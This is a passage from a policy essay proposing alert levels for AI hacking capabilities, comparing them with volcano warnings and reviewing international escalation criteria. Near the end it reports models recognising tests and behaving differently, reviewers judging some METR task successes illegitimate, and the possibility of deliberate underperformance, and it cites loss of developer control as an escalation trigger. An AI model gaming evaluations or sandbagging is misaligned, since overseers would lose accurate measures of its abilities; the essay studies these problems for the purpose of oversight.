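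A missed deadline should count against the developer. Under METR's template, a company halts further development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities. The same default would work here, with the alert level rising automatically if a score isn't checked within the month.

The public body publishes the level, the range of scores, the method of testing, the estimate of *p* and the date of the next review within two weeks of its decision (assumption). METR's template also allows two weeks, but they start only when the model goes on sale, so a model that the company uses only internally could stay unreported. The public body should leave the attack methods out of the notice and disclose whether the developer removed anything else.

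The body reviews the alert level after every monthly test. It lowers the level if two teams find that the earlier score was too high, or if the model keeps failing against networks with up-to-date defences. Either result has to hold for two months (assumption). A period without attacks is not a reason to lower the level.

### Escalating a warning across borders

The main published proposal for international escalation starts from incidents. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, set out eight criteria that officials would apply in order:

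1. AI was one of the causes.
2. The incident is within scope, which excludes military use, for example.
3. It meets one of a few conditions for immediate escalation. These include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control.
4. If not, officials decide whether to judge it alone or as part of a pattern.
5. They rate the harm on a five-level scale.
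6. They ask whether containing it requires countries to work together.
7. They ask whether any irreversible harm reaches beyond the country affected.
8. A near miss can still justify an alert if it reveals a weakness that other developers or countries share.

The third criterion applies before anyone has confirmed harm, because the time to intervene is short and no single organisation can see the whole danger. A developer whose weights are stolen, for example, will probably never see what the thief does with them. Gomez and Machado compared their criteria with the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 and found that such rules can miss incidents for several reasons. Some rules apply only after harm is confirmed. Some cover only single events, so they miss harms that become apparent only when many small harms are added up. Others depend on legal questions that nobody can answer quickly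 in a crisis, such as whether an incident infringed fundamental rights.

The proposal would add a requirement to escalate any loss of control, however minor its effects. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would arguably count, so OpenAI would have had to escalate it when it found out.

Gomez and Machado's criteria would probably not catch a model that scores 27 hours in a laboratory, because it has not yet caused an incident. The capability trigger covers the months before an incident. The criteria cover cases that the trigger would miss, such as a weaker model that hundreds of criminals use for small thefts. However, they depend on developers sharing data, and intelligence agencies and journalists have found some state influence campaigns that left no trace in any developer's systems.

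The two could share one channel. A government that declares Level 2 could tell other governments the same day, since attackers can use a model from anywhere. The United States and China could also use the three conditions for immediate escalation as a starting list for their own channel.

### Where AI differs from a volcano or a tsunami

Japanese forecasters can set a volcano's threshold from its past eruptions, but severe AI harms have few precedents. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes three attacks that AI carried out largely by itself: a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, the Hugging Face break-in, and a suspected Chinese operation against government bodies in an Asian country. The firm sells cyber defence and has reason to stress the threat, yet none of the three attacks seems to have caused close to $10 billion in damage. Designers can't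 base a danger threshold on past attacks, so the 160 hours used here is a guess.

Alerts can still be raised in stages, since Pinatubo's scientists did so without a record of earlier unrest. The long history of attacks by human hackers also gives some support to the comparison. Karnofsky describes how analysts start from such events and estimate how much more often they would happen if many more people had the skill. Testers also have an advantage over volcanologists, because they can try out an attack on a copy of a network.

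AI also differs from natural hazards because the developer builds the hazard and can stop. This weakens the lesson that warning time is fixed, but makes the lesson about independence more important, because a developer, unlike a volcanologist, can earn money from the hazard. The best defence of the comparison is that although one company can stop, a hospital or a bank can't stop any of them, so the ability reaches it much as a natural hazard would. AISI found that leading models with published weights match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If a developer holds back a model for eight months, anyone may be able to download an equally capable one by then.

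Waiting periods suit AI alerts poorly because a released model's ability does not die down as volcanic unrest can. Fixed review dates are still useful because the danger also depends on defences, which can improve. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud, where early losses might lead banks to invest in detection before the damage grew too large. An alert level could then fall even though the models had become no weaker.

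A model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a seismometer doesn't change how magma behaves. On METR's tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert. Such cheating makes scores too high. A model that did badly on purpose would make them too low, and a factor of 1.5 for ordinary error would not cover that shortfall. This difference does the most to weaken the lesson that better monitoring brings better warnings, because more tests of the same kind could repeat the same mistake.

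The argument for acting when nobody can rule out the danger becomes stronger. A defender of the comparison can reply that instruments can mislead forecasters about natural hazards too, as at Asama in 2019, where forecasters responded by looking for a different sign. Under METR's template, testers try what someone who had stolen the model's weights would try, including retraining the model to attempt harmful tasks. Records of ordinary use provide another check, since a model has less incentive to underperform when doing a customer's work.

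Finally, an evacuation order has no effect on the magma, but a warning about AI can prompt rivals to speed up or attackers to try using the capability. Anthropic worried about rivals when METR studied how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones rested on undisclosed evidence.

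So the advice to publish regularly and in full has to be relaxed somewhat. The advice to tell people what to do still holds, because "install repairs within hours" doesn't help an attacker. A supporter of publishing could also argue that attackers usually know what AI tools can do already. An executive at the security firm Forescout told ITPro that these tools were already "a standard part of the attacker toolkit". That argument is weaker for rivals, who gain something just from learning that an ability is possible. For a new ability, the public body could tell defenders first and publish the score a few weeks later.
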